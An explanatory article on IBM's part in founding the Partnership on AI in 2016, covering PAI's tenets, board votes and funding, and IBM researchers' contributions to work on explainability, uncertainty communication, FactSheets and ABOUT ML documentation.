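# IBM as a founding member of the Partnership on AI

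## How and why IBM helped found the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit that studies the effects of artificial intelligence and recommends good practice to the people who build and use it. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016 under its full name, the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. PAI describes itself as multistakeholder, meaning companies, academics and civil society groups all belong to it. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its goals as developing and sharing best practices, advancing public understanding of AI, giving its members a place to talk, and encouraging socially useful applications. It has grown to more than 100 partner organisations, according to *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, a profile by the MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders.

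### From private talks to the announcement

PAI grew out of conversations among company researchers. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) reports that these had gone on for about a year by the time of the launch, and that the idea of a joint nonprofit came up earlier in 2016. Eric Horvitz, then director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, mentioned "early discussions among colleagues" in a comment for Hager's *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI* (2016). Neither Horvitz nor eWeek named the person who first raised the idea or described what IBM's researchers contributed.

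The plan leaked about four weeks before the launch. John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* (available as a Stanford University repost, *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*) that researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet had been meeting to discuss the impact of AI on jobs, transport and warfare. His sources were four people involved in the effort who were not authorised to discuss it publicly. The group did not yet have a name. A memorandum circulating among the five companies set out a tentative plan to announce the group in mid-September. At least one question was still open, because DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, had asked to take part separately. Another source told Markoff that the group was modelled on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental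 organisations work together on freedom of expression and privacy.

The announcement came about two weeks later than planned, at the New York headquarters of Watson, IBM's AI division. IBM's press release, which TelecomTV reposted as *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), came with a photograph of Horvitz of Microsoft, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. Ralf Herbrich represented Amazon but is not pictured. The Guardian's *'Partnership on AI' formed by Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft* (2016) reported that Horvitz and Suleyman became interim co-chairs.

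Rossi had joined IBM only the year before, from a professorship in computer science at the University of Padova, according to the biography in SNF Nostos' *Francesca Rossi*. She worked on the formal side of AI: constraint reasoning, preferences, and how groups of people or machines reach collective decisions. She told IBM for a 2020 staff profile that a year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, among scholars from the arts and humanities, had turned her towards AI ethics. IBM wrote in the same profile that she "spearheaded" its efforts as a founding member of PAI, but this is an employer's praise from four years later, and it gives no detail of those efforts. The 2016 press release gives her title simply as AI ethics researcher, which is consistent with scientists having started PAI.

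### Why the number of founders varies

Sources differ on whether PAI had five, six or seven founders. IBM's press release listed "Amazon, DeepMind/Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft", with a slash joining the subsidiary to its parent. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, counted by owner and got five. The launch-day report *Tech titans join to study artificial intelligence* (2016) and DeepMind's own post, Suleyman's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), list DeepMind separately, which makes six. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, also listed separate representatives, Greg Corrado for Google and Suleyman for DeepMind. The Guardian first wrote that Google was involved "explicitly through" DeepMind, then about eleven hours later changed this to say that DeepMind led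 Google's involvement. Because DeepMind had earlier asked for a place of its own, the slash looks like a compromise, though nobody involved has described it as one.

Apple complicates the count further. It was missing from the September launch because it had not yet formalised its membership, though Horvitz said there that talks with the company were under way. On 27 January 2017 PAI announced that Apple had joined "as a founding member", according to TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*. Apple had some basis for the title. Jenny Murphy, speaking for the company, told TechNewsWorld that Tom Gruber and other Apple staff had worked with the group since before the launch, and that Apple had given input on the founding memorandum and PAI's statement of principles.

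That produces a different six, which includes Apple and counts Google and DeepMind as one. PAI uses this version in its FAQ and in *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018). The MacArthur Foundation lists Apple, Google and DeepMind separately and arrives at seven. PAI has not been consistent, since its tenth-anniversary page, *Progress Through Partnership*, goes back to the original five. All of these lists include IBM.

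### The tenets, the research areas and the promise not to lobby

The founders published eight principles with the launch. PAI calls them tenets, and its members "endeavor to uphold" them. In paraphrase, from the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, they are:

1. AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible.
2. Members will educate the public, listen to it, and answer its questions.
3. Research and discussion on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI should be open.
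4. AI researchers and developers should engage with a broad range of stakeholders and be accountable to them.
5. The business community should have representatives in the work, so that members understand the concerns of particular industries.
6. Members will try to maximise the benefits of AI and deal with its problems. They will protect privacy and security, respect the interests of everyone whom AI may affect, keep researchers socially responsible, make the technology robust and secure, and oppose uses that would violate human rights or international conventions.
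7. People should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate.
8. AI scientists and engineers should cooperate with, trust and be open with one another.

Horvitz described some of the drafting in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016). He said he had felt free to decide on Microsoft's behalf, but as drafts went back and forth he got the sense that lawyers at other companies, which he did not name, were checking what the words would mean for business. He thought nobody felt compromised by the final text.

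Most of that text would be hard to break, because members only "seek", "strive" and "work to" do things. The clause on human rights and international conventions is more binding, at least on paper. It would seem to cover automated weapons and surveillance, but Statt, in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*, questioned how PAI could stop a member from taking a defence or policing contract. When reporters pressed the founders on whether they meant to govern the field, the founders answered that PAI was in no way a regulator. Suleyman said that the members were there to learn from one another.

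Two of the tenets reflect concerns that IBM shared. The fifth provides for the involvement of business users, and Rossi said in the press release that PAI would give "consumer and industrial users of cognitive systems a vital voice" ("cognitive" was IBM's preferred word for its AI products). The seventh concerns interpretability, which IBM was also demanding in its own publications that month. These overlaps don't show that IBM wrote either tenet. The same week, Horvitz complained to Xconomy that AI systems' ability to explain their reasoning lagged far behind the reasoning itself, so Microsoft had as much reason as IBM to want the seventh.

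According to the press release, PAI would also conduct research and publish it under an open licence. The research would cover ethics (including fairness and inclusion), privacy, transparency, interoperability, collaboration between people and AI systems, and whether the technology is reliable and trustworthy. The founders promised to fund this work for several years, and non-corporate members were to hold half the seats on the board.

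PAI also said that it "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". The Guardian's reporter put the words "does not intend" in quotation marks, and eWeek wrote that the promise held "for the moment at least". PAI has kept to the wording since, but has added to it. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), its executive director at the time told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that PAI was not a lobbying organisation but did intend to be a resource for policymakers. PAI has since moved much closer to government. It dates its entry into "the policy sphere" to 2023, when it held its first policy forum, and in 2025 it helped draft the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Whether that counts as lobbying depends on the definition. The promise bound only PAI, so IBM and the other founders remained free to lobby themselves.

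### IBM's stated reasons

IBM's fullest statement of its thinking at the time is *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, a paper by Guruduth Banavar, then its chief science officer for cognitive computing and a vice president of IBM Research. The paper is dated September 2016, the month PAI launched. Banavar does not mention PAI in it, and comes closest when saying that IBM was working with clients, business partners "as well as competitors" on best practices for deploying AI safely. The paper is therefore good evidence of what IBM thought when it helped found PAI, but weaker evidence of why it did so.

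Banavar first explains why IBM preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". IBM wanted to build systems that extend human expertise and saw little commercial or social need for systems that replicate it. The preferred term was partly a description of IBM's products and partly public relations. Banavar is open about the public relations, writing that the term "artificial intelligence", which suggests a forced choice between human and machine intelligence, is perhaps the biggest obstacle to calming public anxiety about AI.

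Banavar's central argument is that society will get the benefits of AI only if people trust it. People trust things that behave as they expect, such as a cash machine that registers a deposit or a car that stops when the driver brakes. Some of that trust comes with repeated use, but Banavar argues that the rest needs agreed practices. An ethics adviser should assess a product as part of its management, and developers should run field tests for ethical problems before a wide release. Systems should be able to explain, in terms that people understand, why they recommended a particular output. The examples come from health care and finance, where rules such as HIPAA (the US law on health information) and Basel III (the international banking standards) already shape what an explanation has to contain. The companies that develop AI, the industries that apply it and the agencies that regulate it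 are collectively responsible for keeping to these practices.

That December, Banavar publicly extended this reasoning to an industry body. In *What it Will Take for Us to Trust AI*, which first appeared in the *Harvard Business Review*, Banavar (2016) wrote that developers had to settle questions of bias, accountability and values in a way that satisfied both industry and the public, and that this was why IBM was working with "some of its fiercest competitors" in PAI. Banavar ended the article by calling trust essential to adoption, and also advised business leaders to include trust and accountability in their criteria for choosing AI systems. In a later piece for HuffPost, Banavar put the reason in more civic terms, writing that scientists share responsibility with business, government and civil society for the consequences of their work.

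The commercial version is more persuasive because it explains why a company would spend money. IBM was selling AI to other businesses, and a hospital or bank that cannot account for a system's advice has good reason not to buy it. Rossi said in her 2020 profile that IBM's clients want to know whether they can trust its systems to be fair, transparent and explainable, and that the clients' own customers want the same assurance. IBM had made this argument before the launch. Banavar (2016) used the cash machine and brake examples that August in *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, when summarising IBM's reply to a White House request for views on AI.

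### Public fear and the threat of regulation

Journalists at the time suspected more self-interested motives. Parloff wrote in *Fortune* that PAI appeared to be at least partly an attempt to defuse public concern about AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why tech giants are forming an AI coalition* gave the same explanation and cited recent failures: Microsoft's chatbot Tay had begun posting offensive messages within a day of its release, and a driver had died in a Tesla running on Autopilot. When Apple joined, Vanian (2017) pointed out in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* that the companies, though rivals, all stood to gain from countering negative attitudes to AI.

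The journalists were right about fear, and the founders more or less agreed. Horvitz told reporters that an "echo chamber of anxiety" about AI had helped push him and his colleagues to set up PAI. Banavar's paper has a panel on "myth and misunderstanding", which covers job losses, privacy and human-level AI. For IBM this is hardly a separate motive, because a company that believes customers must trust AI before they adopt it will want to calm the public for the same reason. Horvitz also gave Xconomy a different reason, that research on the social effects of AI had fallen behind the technology and designers were often unaware of bias in their own systems until someone pointed it out.

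The evidence that the companies wanted to head off regulation is weaker. It comes mostly from Markoff, who wrote that a main concern in the industry was that regulators would step in and make rules, and that the companies were therefore trying to create a "self-policing organization". Markoff cited no source for that sentence, and *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, treats it as his inference. Statt also described regulation as "looming", again without attributing this to a founder.

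IBM's own people accepted a role for government in AI but also warned against restricting the technology. David Kenny, who ran the Watson division, told Markoff that IBM respected government's role but that policies often lag behind technologies. Banavar called governments important partners in August and put regulators among those responsible for AI in September. The September paper nonetheless concludes that the risks of AI are manageable and that it would be a "far greater risk" to "stifle or otherwise inhibit" it. A company with that view would probably welcome an industry body whose good practice made new laws look less urgent, and the promise not to lobby would not prevent that effect. No named person from IBM gave this as a reason for joining, but Banavar did give trust as a reason, in print, within ten weeks of the launch.

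## IBM's board seat and money: what a founding company controls

IBM took a seat on PAI's board at the launch and committed to help fund it for several years. Horvitz told Xconomy that week that the founders were designing a "fiercely independent" nonprofit. PAI's independence from a company that funds it and votes on its board depends on its rules for votes and gifts.

### The rules

PAI's bylaws, which it provides on request and summarises in Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. PAI began with six of each. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each took one company seat, and Google and DeepMind shared the sixth, which rotates between them each year. THE Journal's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board for Partnership on AI* (2017) reports that Apple's Tom Gruber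 and six others filled the remaining seats in January 2017.

PAI's directors guide and approve its overall research and strategic framework and vote on every application to become a partner, but they do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. PAI says this stops directors from dictating findings, even when those findings go against the profit interests of the founding companies.

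Every for-profit partner makes an annual charitable contribution. PAI treats "primary corporate funding" as general operating support, so the donor cannot tie it to a project and gets no goods or services in return.

PAI also has a conflict-of-interest policy, described in its 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). Directors must disclose any financial interest in a transaction or arrangement the board is considering. The description does not mention projects whose conclusions could affect IBM's business, a conflict IBM's director would be more likely to face.

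### One vote in eighteen

The roster in Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, a snapshot from before August 2025, shows how the rules work out. It has 18 directors, who came from these organisations (an asterisk marks a founding company):

| Companies | Other organisations |
|---|---|
| Amazon* | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |
| Apple* | AI Collaborative |
| DeepMind* (the seat shared with Google) | BBC Research & Development |
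| IBM* | Brookings Institution |
| Meta* (formerly Facebook) | Brown University |
| Microsoft* | Ford Foundation |
| Capital One | University of Pretoria |
| Intel | University of Washington |
| OpenAI | Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation |

The nine–nine split holds only if OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, counts as a company and the BBC, a public broadcaster, does not. PAI does not publish its own classification.

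PAI's summary does not state what majority a motion needs either. If it is a simple majority of the full board, a motion needs ten votes. IBM had one vote, about 5.6% of the total, so it needed nine other directors to pass a motion and could not block one alone. The six founding companies together had a third of the votes. They needed four more votes to pass a motion and three more to force a tie, which would normally defeat it. All nine companies voting together could have defeated a motion but not passed one, and the same was true of the other nine directors.

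The founding companies had half the votes on the original board of twelve, enough to block a motion on their own. They lost that power as the board grew. In 2024 the Partnership on AI appointed six directors at once, completing what it called a planned expansion. Even if the bylaws required a two-thirds majority, the six founders would now be one vote short of blocking a motion.

The 2024 tax return lists the same 18 directors but appears to report 19 voting members. The 19th is probably Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, who would then break any nine–nine tie. An older PAI roster, from when Finlay was acting executive director, also looks uneven. It lists people from all six founding companies, with both Google and DeepMind represented, but only five outside directors besides Finlay. There may have been a vacancy, or PAI may have counted Finlay as the sixth.

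Suppose that PAI had planned a study of a technology that IBM sold. IBM's director could have argued against the subject and voted against the research framework when the board considered it. If the board had approved the framework anyway, the director would have had no authority over the study's conclusions. IBM could not have prevented PAI from spending IBM's gift on the study, though it could have stopped giving or left PAI. IBM could also vote against a competitor's application to join PAI, but it needed eight other directors to vote the same way to keep the competitor out.

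### The money

The founding companies did not disclose how much they had promised PAI. PAI's tax filings help a little. US nonprofits report their finances each year on a public return called Form 990, and the news organisation ProPublica collects the figures in *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. In millions of dollars, they are:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
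|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

PAI received $17.7 million in its first two years and spent less than $4 million of it. This is consistent with large founding grants, although the totals mix company and foundation money. PAI then ran a deficit for five years in a row and spent more than half of its reserve. At the end of 2018, its net assets would have covered nearly two years of spending at the 2019 rate, but five years later they covered about ten months.

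The 2024 return also shows how far PAI relies on large donors. To qualify as a publicly supported charity, PAI must calculate how much each private donor gave above 2% of its total support over five years. For 2020 to 2024, that threshold was about $700,000, and the amounts above it came to $15.0 million, or 43% of the $35.0 million total. Large donors' actual share was higher because the calculation leaves out the first $700,000 from each. The figures combine companies and foundations, and IBM may or may not be among these donors.

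The Partnership on AI reports that 53% of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. These shares add up to 100% without rent, which made up about 6% of revenue in 2024, so they may cover only gifts.

PAI's governance page and annual report don't include a figure for IBM's contributions, and neither do the yearly totals in the tax returns. If 2025 revenue was close to 2024's $9.0 million, companies gave roughly $4.8 million that year. An equal split among the six founding companies would be $0.8 million each, or 9% of revenue. IBM probably gave less than that because other corporate partners also pay, but the rules don't require equal gifts, so it could have given more.

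### Whether the money shapes the agenda

A company may be able to influence PAI without votes if PAI needs its money. Staff who depend on the same companies year after year have a reason to choose subjects those companies find acceptable, even without being told to. PAI says corporate gifts are not earmarked, so that funders do not gain undue influence over its agenda or programmes. It adds that partners contribute collectively to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them.

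The ban on earmarking prevents IBM from paying for a favourable study, but it does less to limit PAI's dependence on corporate funders. General operating support pays for salaries and overheads, and about 69% of PAI's spending in 2024 went on staff. Withdrawing a project grant would put one project at risk, whereas withdrawing general support would affect the whole budget. The word "primary" in PAI's rule also seems to leave room for other corporate gifts with a purpose attached. Partnership on AI's *Announcements* includes a December 2024 notice that PAI and Microsoft had launched a fund to support a new AI expert group.

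The rule about projects has a similar gap. It covers what a study concludes, but the agenda depends mostly on which studies are done, and the board approves the framework for deciding that. The board also approves the chief executive's salary. In 2018 Lyons told Congress that PAI's activities were "deliberately determined by its Partners" and, in the same testimony, promised that no partner would dictate to it. Both statements can be true because the companies as a group have a good deal of say in PAI's direction, although no single company can set it.

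Companies' influence over the Partnership on AI (PAI) is limited because they hold only half the board seats and provide only half the budget. Company directors need at least one vote from outside their group to approve a strategy, and foundations could keep a smaller PAI going if some companies left. But foundations are also donors with board seats. An earlier version of PAI's governance page names the MacArthur and Ford foundations among its funders, and staff from both have served as directors. Civil society groups without money to give have less leverage. When one of them leaves, as the digital-rights group Access Now did, PAI loses credibility but not a corporate contribution.

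PAI's filings and governance statements describe no case of a company stopping or softening a project. Such documents would be unlikely to mention one, and a subject that staff never proposed would leave no record anywhere. The argument from dependence is therefore plausible for the companies collectively, but it rests on incentives rather than a known incident. It is weaker for IBM alone because, on the rough figures above, PAI could survive losing IBM's money, while losing all its corporate donors would cost it about half its income.

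In October 2025 PAI launched the SAIGE Council, a group of outside researchers that PAI says will help keep its work independent and rigorous. The council's role is advisory, so it does not change who votes or who funds PAI.

### From Rossi to Docktor

Francesca Rossi held IBM's seat from the founding until August 2025. ProPublica's records list her as an unpaid director every year from 2017 to 2024. By the time of the 18-member roster, she also chaired the audit committee, which reviews PAI's tax return with the chief executive and chief financial officer. The role let an IBM employee help check PAI's finances but gave her no extra authority over its research.

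PAI's older profile of Rossi says that she "represents IBM" on the board. This is in slight tension with the governance page, which describes directors as fiduciaries, meaning they have a legal duty to put the organisation's interests first. In principle, Rossi could speak for IBM in a discussion but had to vote for what was good for PAI. The public documents do not record her votes, so there is no way to tell whether she ever argued for IBM's position and then voted differently.

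In practice, the founding companies have treated the board seats as theirs to fill. When Horvitz left in 2024, Natasha Crampton joined from Microsoft. Prem Natarajan, who had once sat on the board for Amazon, returned that year as a director from Capital One, while Rohit Prasad held Amazon's seat. It is unclear from PAI's summary of the bylaws whether founders have a right to a seat or the board keeps choosing their nominees.

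On 14 August 2025, the Partnership on AI announced that Roslyn Docktor, IBM's vice president for technology and science policy, would join the board as Rossi's term ended. Helen King of Google DeepMind joined as her colleague Ben Coppin left. Christina Colclough, founder of The Why Not Lab, which works on technology and workers' rights, joined as William Covington of the University of Washington left. If The Why Not Lab counts as a non-company organisation, the balance between company and non-company board members stayed the same.

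Rossi came from research, while Docktor runs IBM's public policy agenda on AI, privacy, cybersecurity and quantum computing. She has also testified before legislators. By then PAI was doing much more policy work than at its founding, which may be why IBM chose a policy executive. Neither organisation explained the choice in the announcement.

It is unclear whether Docktor served on the board for any length of time. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* names only Colclough and King as its "two new board members". It mentions Rossi only as a founding director who had received a ChangeMaker award, which PAI gives to people who have contributed to the partnership and to responsible AI. PAI may have omitted Docktor by mistake, or Docktor may have left before PAI wrote the report or never started.

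In 2026, the Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora of the BBC as board chair. He succeeded Apple's Jerremy Holland, who became chair emeritus when his term ended. Natarajan and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, became vice-chairs. None of the three new leaders comes from a founding company, unlike the two previous chairs, Horvitz and Holland. The announcement does not mention IBM or list all the directors, so it does not show whether IBM still has a seat.

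IBM remains a partner, according to the 2025 annual report, so under PAI's rules it should still be making a yearly contribution. If it no longer has a director, its staff can still take part in PAI's projects, but it has no vote on strategy or on which organisations join.

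## What IBM's staff contributed to working groups and publications

IBM's staff could contribute to PAI's work by joining its working groups or writing papers with its researchers. The papers list each author's employer, so IBM's part in them is fairly clear, but its part in the working groups is much harder to establish.

### How the working groups ran

PAI started with six broad themes and let its partners narrow them down. Heer (2018), a member of one of the groups, described the process in *The Partnership on AI*. Partners discussed the themes at a meeting in Berlin in October 2017 and then answered surveys. This led to three working groups in the first half of 2018, on labour and the economy; fairness, transparency and accountability; and safety-critical AI, meaning AI in fields such as medicine and transport where unsafe behaviour could do serious harm. PAI's tenth-anniversary timeline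 lists a fourth group for 2018, on social and societal influences. PAI did not mention that group when it published the first charters in August, so the group probably started later that year.

Two co-chairs from partner organisations led each of the first three groups, and each group's members wrote a charter setting out their questions and possible outputs. In the safety group's charter, available as Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), members asked who should define safety and how to measure it. They proposed producing recommendations, datasets, benchmarks or contests. Project teams would meet in person and online, then publish their work or present it at workshops.

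The fairness group had 70 members when it launched, according to Partnership on AI's *"Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" Working Group launches in London* (2018). Heer listed four projects that came out of its first meeting, in May 2018. One team would write introductory guides to fairness, transparency and accountability, and another would collect case studies. A third would set up or endorse technical contests, and the last would look for ways to bring under-represented communities into technology policy. The group met again at Princeton that August.

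PAI's labour group produced the *AI, Labor, and Economy Case Studies Compendium*, and PAI warned in the preface that readers should not take it as the view of any organisation or individual in the group. An IBM employee could have helped to write such a text without IBM endorsing it.

By August 2018 the first three working groups had more than 150 members. Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters* (2018) names the six co-chairs, who came from DeepMind, Microsoft, McKinsey, Princeton University, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Centre for Internet and Society. None came from IBM. PAI did not name the ordinary members in this post or in its launch announcements, so these documents do not show which groups, if any, IBM employees joined, though it would be surprising if a founding company had sent nobody.

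### Who received the explanations

IBM's contribution is clearer in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), a study of how organisations explain the predictions of their machine-learning models. It drew on interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Ruchir Puri of IBM Research was one of the ten authors, and three others had PAI affiliations. IBM had argued since before PAI's launch that people would trust AI more if it could explain its recommendations, and the study looked at whether those people were getting any explanations.

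The authors used two sets of interviews. The company Fiddler Labs led about twenty hour-long interviews with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The interviewers asked how these teams built their models, what went wrong, and whether explanations would help.

The main findings come from the other set of interviews, with roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations, most of them PAI partners. The interviews lasted between thirty minutes and two hours. The authors asked what kinds of explanation each organisation used, who saw them and for what purpose. About a third of the interviewees were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

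Explanations mostly went to engineers, who used them to find faults in a model or check it before release. In the paper's eight examples from practice, five explanations were for machine-learning engineers, and one each was for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None was for the borrower, the policyholder or the person whose post a moderator removed.

One organisation used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to help lenders explain their credit models. The method treats each input, such as income or age, as a player in a game and divides the model's prediction among the players. The time needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so companies use approximations. Risk analysts checked the results before launch to see whether the model relied on the same inputs a person would. Customer support staff could also use the results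 to tell an applicant, for example, that age accounted for 55% of a decision. But the organisation did not yet show the explanations to applicants directly.

That figure would not tell a rejected applicant what to do next. A counterfactual explanation would be more useful, because it describes a change that would have altered the result, such as earning $5,000 more. Organisations liked this approach, but the nearest counterfactual may be impossible to achieve, and the authors found no settled way to choose a good one.

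Other methods failed in ways that were informative to engineers but no use to customers. At one company, a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on people's mouths, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and tended to pick out extreme cases who resembled hardly anyone. Three organisations also raised privacy concerns, since an explanation can reveal information about the model or the data behind it.

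The gap between engineers and affected people may have been wider elsewhere. PAI's partners had joined a body that promoted understandable AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than most companies. The interviews are too few to show how common each practice was, and they describe 2019, when the examples were mostly scoring and classification models. The organisations in the case studies are anonymous, so it is unclear whether IBM is one of them.

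Puri's authorship is the strongest evidence of IBM's involvement, although the authors did not say who did which part of the work. They also thanked four other IBM employees, Amit Dhurandhar, Francesca Rossi, Kush Varshney and Dennis Wei, for "advice, contributions, and/or support", but this does not show that any of the four approved the conclusions. Some of the people thanked were probably interviewees, because certain organisations had asked to be left out of the acknowledgements.

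PAI then worked on how to explain models to outsiders. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a closed, day-long workshop where academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers tried to develop a shared language for explainability. None of the paper's four authors came from IBM.

### Telling people how sure a model is

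IBM had a larger part in PAI's next paper on transparency, *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán et al., 2020). Three of its fifteen authors, Yunfeng Zhang, Q. Vera Liao and Prasanna Sattigeri, were from IBM Research, and Intel also had three. The paper argued that explanations were not enough. For example, a doctor may understand why a model made a prediction and still not know whether the model had enough information to make it.

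The paper distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as an unreliable medical test, and collecting more results from the same test will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If its training data included few young patients, its predictions for them would be less certain, and more data about them would help.

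A stated probability also has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the event happens. Among patients whom a calibrated model gives a 10% chance of breast cancer, about 10% have it. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but doctors couldn't use it to work out who was ill.

The paper uses breast cancer as its running example. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of having the disease. Her doctor could call this "low risk", but people attach very different numbers to such words. Readers of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took "very likely" to mean about 60%, when the panel meant more than 90%. Some people also misread figures, thinking that 10 in 100 is a bigger risk than 1 in 10.

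The doctor could instead use an icon array, a chart of 100 small figures with ten shaded, so the patient can see both the ten people with cancer and the ninety without it. This also guards against framing, the tendency to react differently to a chance of surviving than to the equivalent chance of dying.

If the model had been trained on data from few patients like her, the 10% would be uncertain. The authors suggested showing this uncertainty with a quantile dot plot, in which each dot stands for an equal share of the possible values. If the dots were widely spread, the doctor would know not to rely too heavily on the single figure.

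The probability also affects what the doctor should do. The authors supposed that missing a cancer was 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and *p* is the probability of cancer, reporting the patient as healthy has an expected loss of 100*p*, and reporting cancer has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Reporting cancer has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. At 10% the expected losses are 10 and 0.9, so the system should flag the patient even though she is probably healthy. A tool that reported only the more likely answer, "no cancer", would hide the reason to investigate.

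The paper reviews earlier research, and its authors did not test these displays on patients or doctors. They were cautious about how well the findings would carry over to real settings and advised developers to test any display with its intended users. Showing uncertainty can also backfire. If a model's error bars for cancer stage are so wide that many healthy patients fall within them, doctors may start to ignore the model altogether.

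Varshney appears in the acknowledgements again, this time with his IBM colleague Richard Tomsett. Between them, the explainability and uncertainty papers list four IBM employees as authors. Neither paper describes itself as the work of a PAI working group or presents its conclusions as IBM's own.

### FactSheets and ABOUT ML

IBM also influenced PAI through research it did independently. In August 2018 IBM Research proposed the FactSheet, a standard document in which the supplier of an AI service states how it built and tested the service and what customers should use it for. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) models the document on the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue in industries such as telecommunications.

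Other researchers had already proposed datasheets, which describe a dataset. Soon afterwards, a team that included Google researchers proposed model cards, which describe a trained model. A FactSheet covers a whole service, which may combine several models. A speech translation service, for example, needs one model to recognise speech, another to translate it and a third to speak the result. Arnold and colleagues argued that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so a customer needs information about the complete service.

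They filled in a sample for a fictitious company that checks fingerprints for door locks in call centres:

| Section | What the sample records |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The service checks whether a fingerprint matches the identity a person has entered. |
| Performance | With settings that admit no impostors in the test, it wrongly rejects 12.4% of genuine attempts. Admitting 1% of impostors lowers this to 6.0%. |
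| Safety | It works less well for children and people with a history of manual labour. People it harms have no means of redress. |
| Security | It passed tests against two kinds of attack. The supplier warns against using it in criminal investigations but has no procedure to prevent this. |
| Lineage | The training data came from three public fingerprint collections. The supplier keeps its training method secret. |

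The sample shows how a FactSheet could help a buyer. The supplier tested the service for bias on its own employees and other office workers, and reported no systematic differences. Elsewhere in the document, it admits that the service works less well for manual workers. A factory owner who read both answers would see that the bias test left out the people likely to have trouble with the lock.

The sample also depends heavily on the supplier, which ran all the tests and could answer "proprietary" rather than disclose something. Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first and expected customers to push suppliers to produce them. They warned that compulsory outside checks could hold back a young industry, a position close to Banavar's 2016 view of regulation. They also wrote that suppliers, customers, standards bodies and civil society would have to agree on the final contents.

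PAI set up such a process with ABOUT ML (Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles). In *ABOUT ML*, Raji and Yang (2019) explained that companies had too many competing templates and no agreement on which worked best. They cited IBM's FactSheet approach to documentation alongside datasheets and model cards, and planned to combine the lessons from this work into shared guidance. Datasheets gave them questions about where data came from and what risks arose in collecting it. They credited FactSheets and model cards with adding questions about a system's overall purpose and design.

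They also faulted the existing templates because large multinational companies had produced most of the corporate ones, and civil rights groups, governments and people affected by the systems had often had no say. PAI therefore invited public comments on each draft and worked with the University of Washington to gather the views of people usually left out of technology policy. A steering committee of 30 people from partner organisations would approve new versions by "rough consensus", a practice borrowed from internet standards bodies.

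Raji and Yang did not name the committee's members. Their paper shows that PAI drew on IBM's published research, but not that anyone from IBM helped write or approve the guidance.

PAI published a reference document for ABOUT ML in 2021. The following year it ran pilots with the United Nations humanitarian office OCHA, the software company Intuit and the company Biologit. PAI says in its timeline that the pilots examined the organisations' transparency practices, but it does not report what they found. It also reports that the White House cited ABOUT ML in its AI Bill of Rights in 2022. The citation shows that policymakers noticed the project, but a pilot in which documentation changed what a company did would be stronger evidence of its effect.

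By 2025 the Partnership on AI (PAI) was paying more attention to what happens after AI models are released. In a report that year, it examined how companies document the effects of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. PAI found that the infrastructure for sharing this information was limited, and it urged policymakers to plan national monitoring. Open models posed a further problem because their use is decentralised, so PAI called for research into how to collect information about their effects. In another 2025 report, it found that transparency efforts largely omitted AI's effects on workers.

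These findings show a limit of the FactSheet. It includes questions about monitoring after release, but the supplier answers them and may know little about how other people use its model.
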